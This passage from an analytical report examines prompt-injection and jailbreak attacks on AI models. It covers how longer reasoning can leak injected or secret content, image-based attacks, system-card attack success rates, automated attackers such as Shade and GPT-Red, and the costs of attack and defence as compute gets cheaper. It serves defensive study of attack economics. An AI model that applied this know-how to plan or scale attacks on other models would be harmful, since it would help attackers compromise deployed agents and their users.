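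The benefit reversed when the attacker could read the reasoning. Every extra token is another chance for the model to write down a secret or harmful advice, even if the final answer leaves it out. If each token had a 1 in 10,000 chance of revealing such content, the risk would be about 1% after 100 tokens and 80% after 16,000. In one model, the share of reasoning that stayed free of injected instructions fell from about 90% to under 20% as the reasoning grew longer. This matters most when the attacker wants the text. An attacker who wants an agent to send an email gains nothing from a bad sentence in its reasoning, unless the agent can use its tools while it reasons.

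Images were another weak point. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) report in *Get RICH or Die Scaling* that attacks on a version of o1 that accepts images still succeeded 39% of the time at the highest level of reasoning shown, down from 46%. They argue that more reasoning can't stop an attack if the model has already misread the picture. They tested this on three related models with different amounts of adversarial training. An instruction to ignore text in an image made the attack much harder on the most robust model, made little difference on the middle one, and didn't help the weakest at all. Answer-time computing therefore seems to add to adversarial training rather than replace it.

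More recent results are mixed. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports how often prompt injections succeeded with and without extended thinking, before adding other safeguards:

| Model and setting | With thinking | Without thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, coding | 7.03% | 17.44% |
| Opus 4.8, graphical interface | 7.14% | 6.21% |
| Opus 4.8, browser | 31.5% | 17.8% |
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 0.41% |
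| Opus 5, graphical interface | 0.54% | 0.39% |
| Opus 5, browser | 3.70% | 4.30% |

Turning on thinking cut the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 by more than half in coding but nearly doubled it in the browser. It made little difference for Opus 5. Moving from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 helped far more than turning thinking on or off.

### Automated attackers and automated checks

The coding and graphical-interface tests used Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that improves through search, reinforcement learning and some human guidance. It made 200 attempts in each scenario. In the coding tests, only 0.56% of attempts against Opus 5 with thinking worked, but at least one worked in 13 of the 40 scenarios. Cheap automation lets an attacker make 200 attempts, so the number of scenarios with a successful attack matters more than the success rate per attempt.

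*Probes*, automated checks that inspect incoming material before the model acts on it, lowered the success rate to 0.18% of attempts and the number of broken scenarios to 4. In the browser, where professional red-teamers supplied the attacks, Anthropic combined probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. No attack on Opus 5 then succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios, with 10 attempts at each. That is a strong result, but if attacks could succeed in about 2.3% of scenarios, a test of this size would still show no successes 5% of the time.

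These tests could understate or overstate the risk from a real attacker. The coding attacker had practised on earlier models, so its attacks may suit Opus 4.8 better than Opus 5. But it also had information about the scenarios and could keep trying after repeated failures, advantages a real attacker would seldom have.

Automation has also changed who can find attacks. OpenAI's GPT-Red easily beat human red-teamers, but it was very expensive to train. For now, the expense favours developers, who can afford such a tool and use it on their own models before release. As the price falls, more attackers will be able to build one, and so will smaller companies that can't afford much testing today.

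### What falling prices make cheaper

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, the research group Epoch AI (2026) estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. For example, the cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in less than 18 months. These price drops reflect better models as well as cheaper chips, so the estimate can't be put directly into the formula for the slopes, which counts computing operations.

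For attackers, this makes it cheaper to write and revise attacks, and it lets a model do some of the work of a skilled person. It need not lower the price of querying the target, since a provider can charge as much for its newest model as it did for the last one. It also doesn't make banned accounts cheaper to replace. Take the earlier lockout example of 1,000 attempts, and suppose the attacker also spends $500 on a model that writes them:

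| Cost to the attacker | Today | Attack-writing model 13 times cheaper | Target's queries 13 times cheaper too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the attempts | $500 | $38 | $38 |
| Queries to the target | $50 | $50 | $4 |
| Replacing banned accounts | $1,600 | $1,600 | $1,600 |
| Total | $2,150 | $1,688 | $1,642 |
| Total if the provider bans nobody | $550 | $88 | $42 |

Cheaper computing makes the attack up to 92% cheaper without bans, but at most about a quarter cheaper with them. A defence that makes attackers pay for something other than AI therefore keeps more of its value as prices fall. This protection fails if attackers can practise on a downloaded model, or if a cheaper, less protected model is good enough for the task.

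Defenders save on filters, automated testing and longer reasoning. The filter that cost $500 a day for a million requests would cost about $38. It would still wrongly refuse 500 honest requests, unless the provider spent some of the savings on a second check of every request the filter flagged.

Human review doesn't get cheaper as fast as computing does. With malicious bug reports, if the price of a repair run fell from 87 cents to 7 cents, a developer's review would still cost $10, and attackers could afford to send far more reports. The project would have to automate most of the review or limit how many reports each account can submit.

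Majumdar and Chavan's model can be used to roughly estimate the effect on deterrence. If searching for a weakness becomes 13 times cheaper for the attacker, the product of the defender's discovery and repair rates must be 13 times as high to deter an attack. If the defender's searches also become 13 times cheaper, the defender can search 13 times as fast at no extra cost, without changing the repair rate. If only the attacker's searches become cheaper, and the defender is starting from nothing, deterrence costs 3.6 times as much.

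The defender is worse off when the attacker pays along the way and can stop at any time, because only the repair rate then matters. In the worked case, the defender had to close a compromise within 42 hours on average to deter such an attacker. If searches become 13 times cheaper and the prize stays the same, this limit falls to about 3 hours, including the time needed to notice the attack. That is far less than the 16 hours Sangfor needs just to repair a filter.
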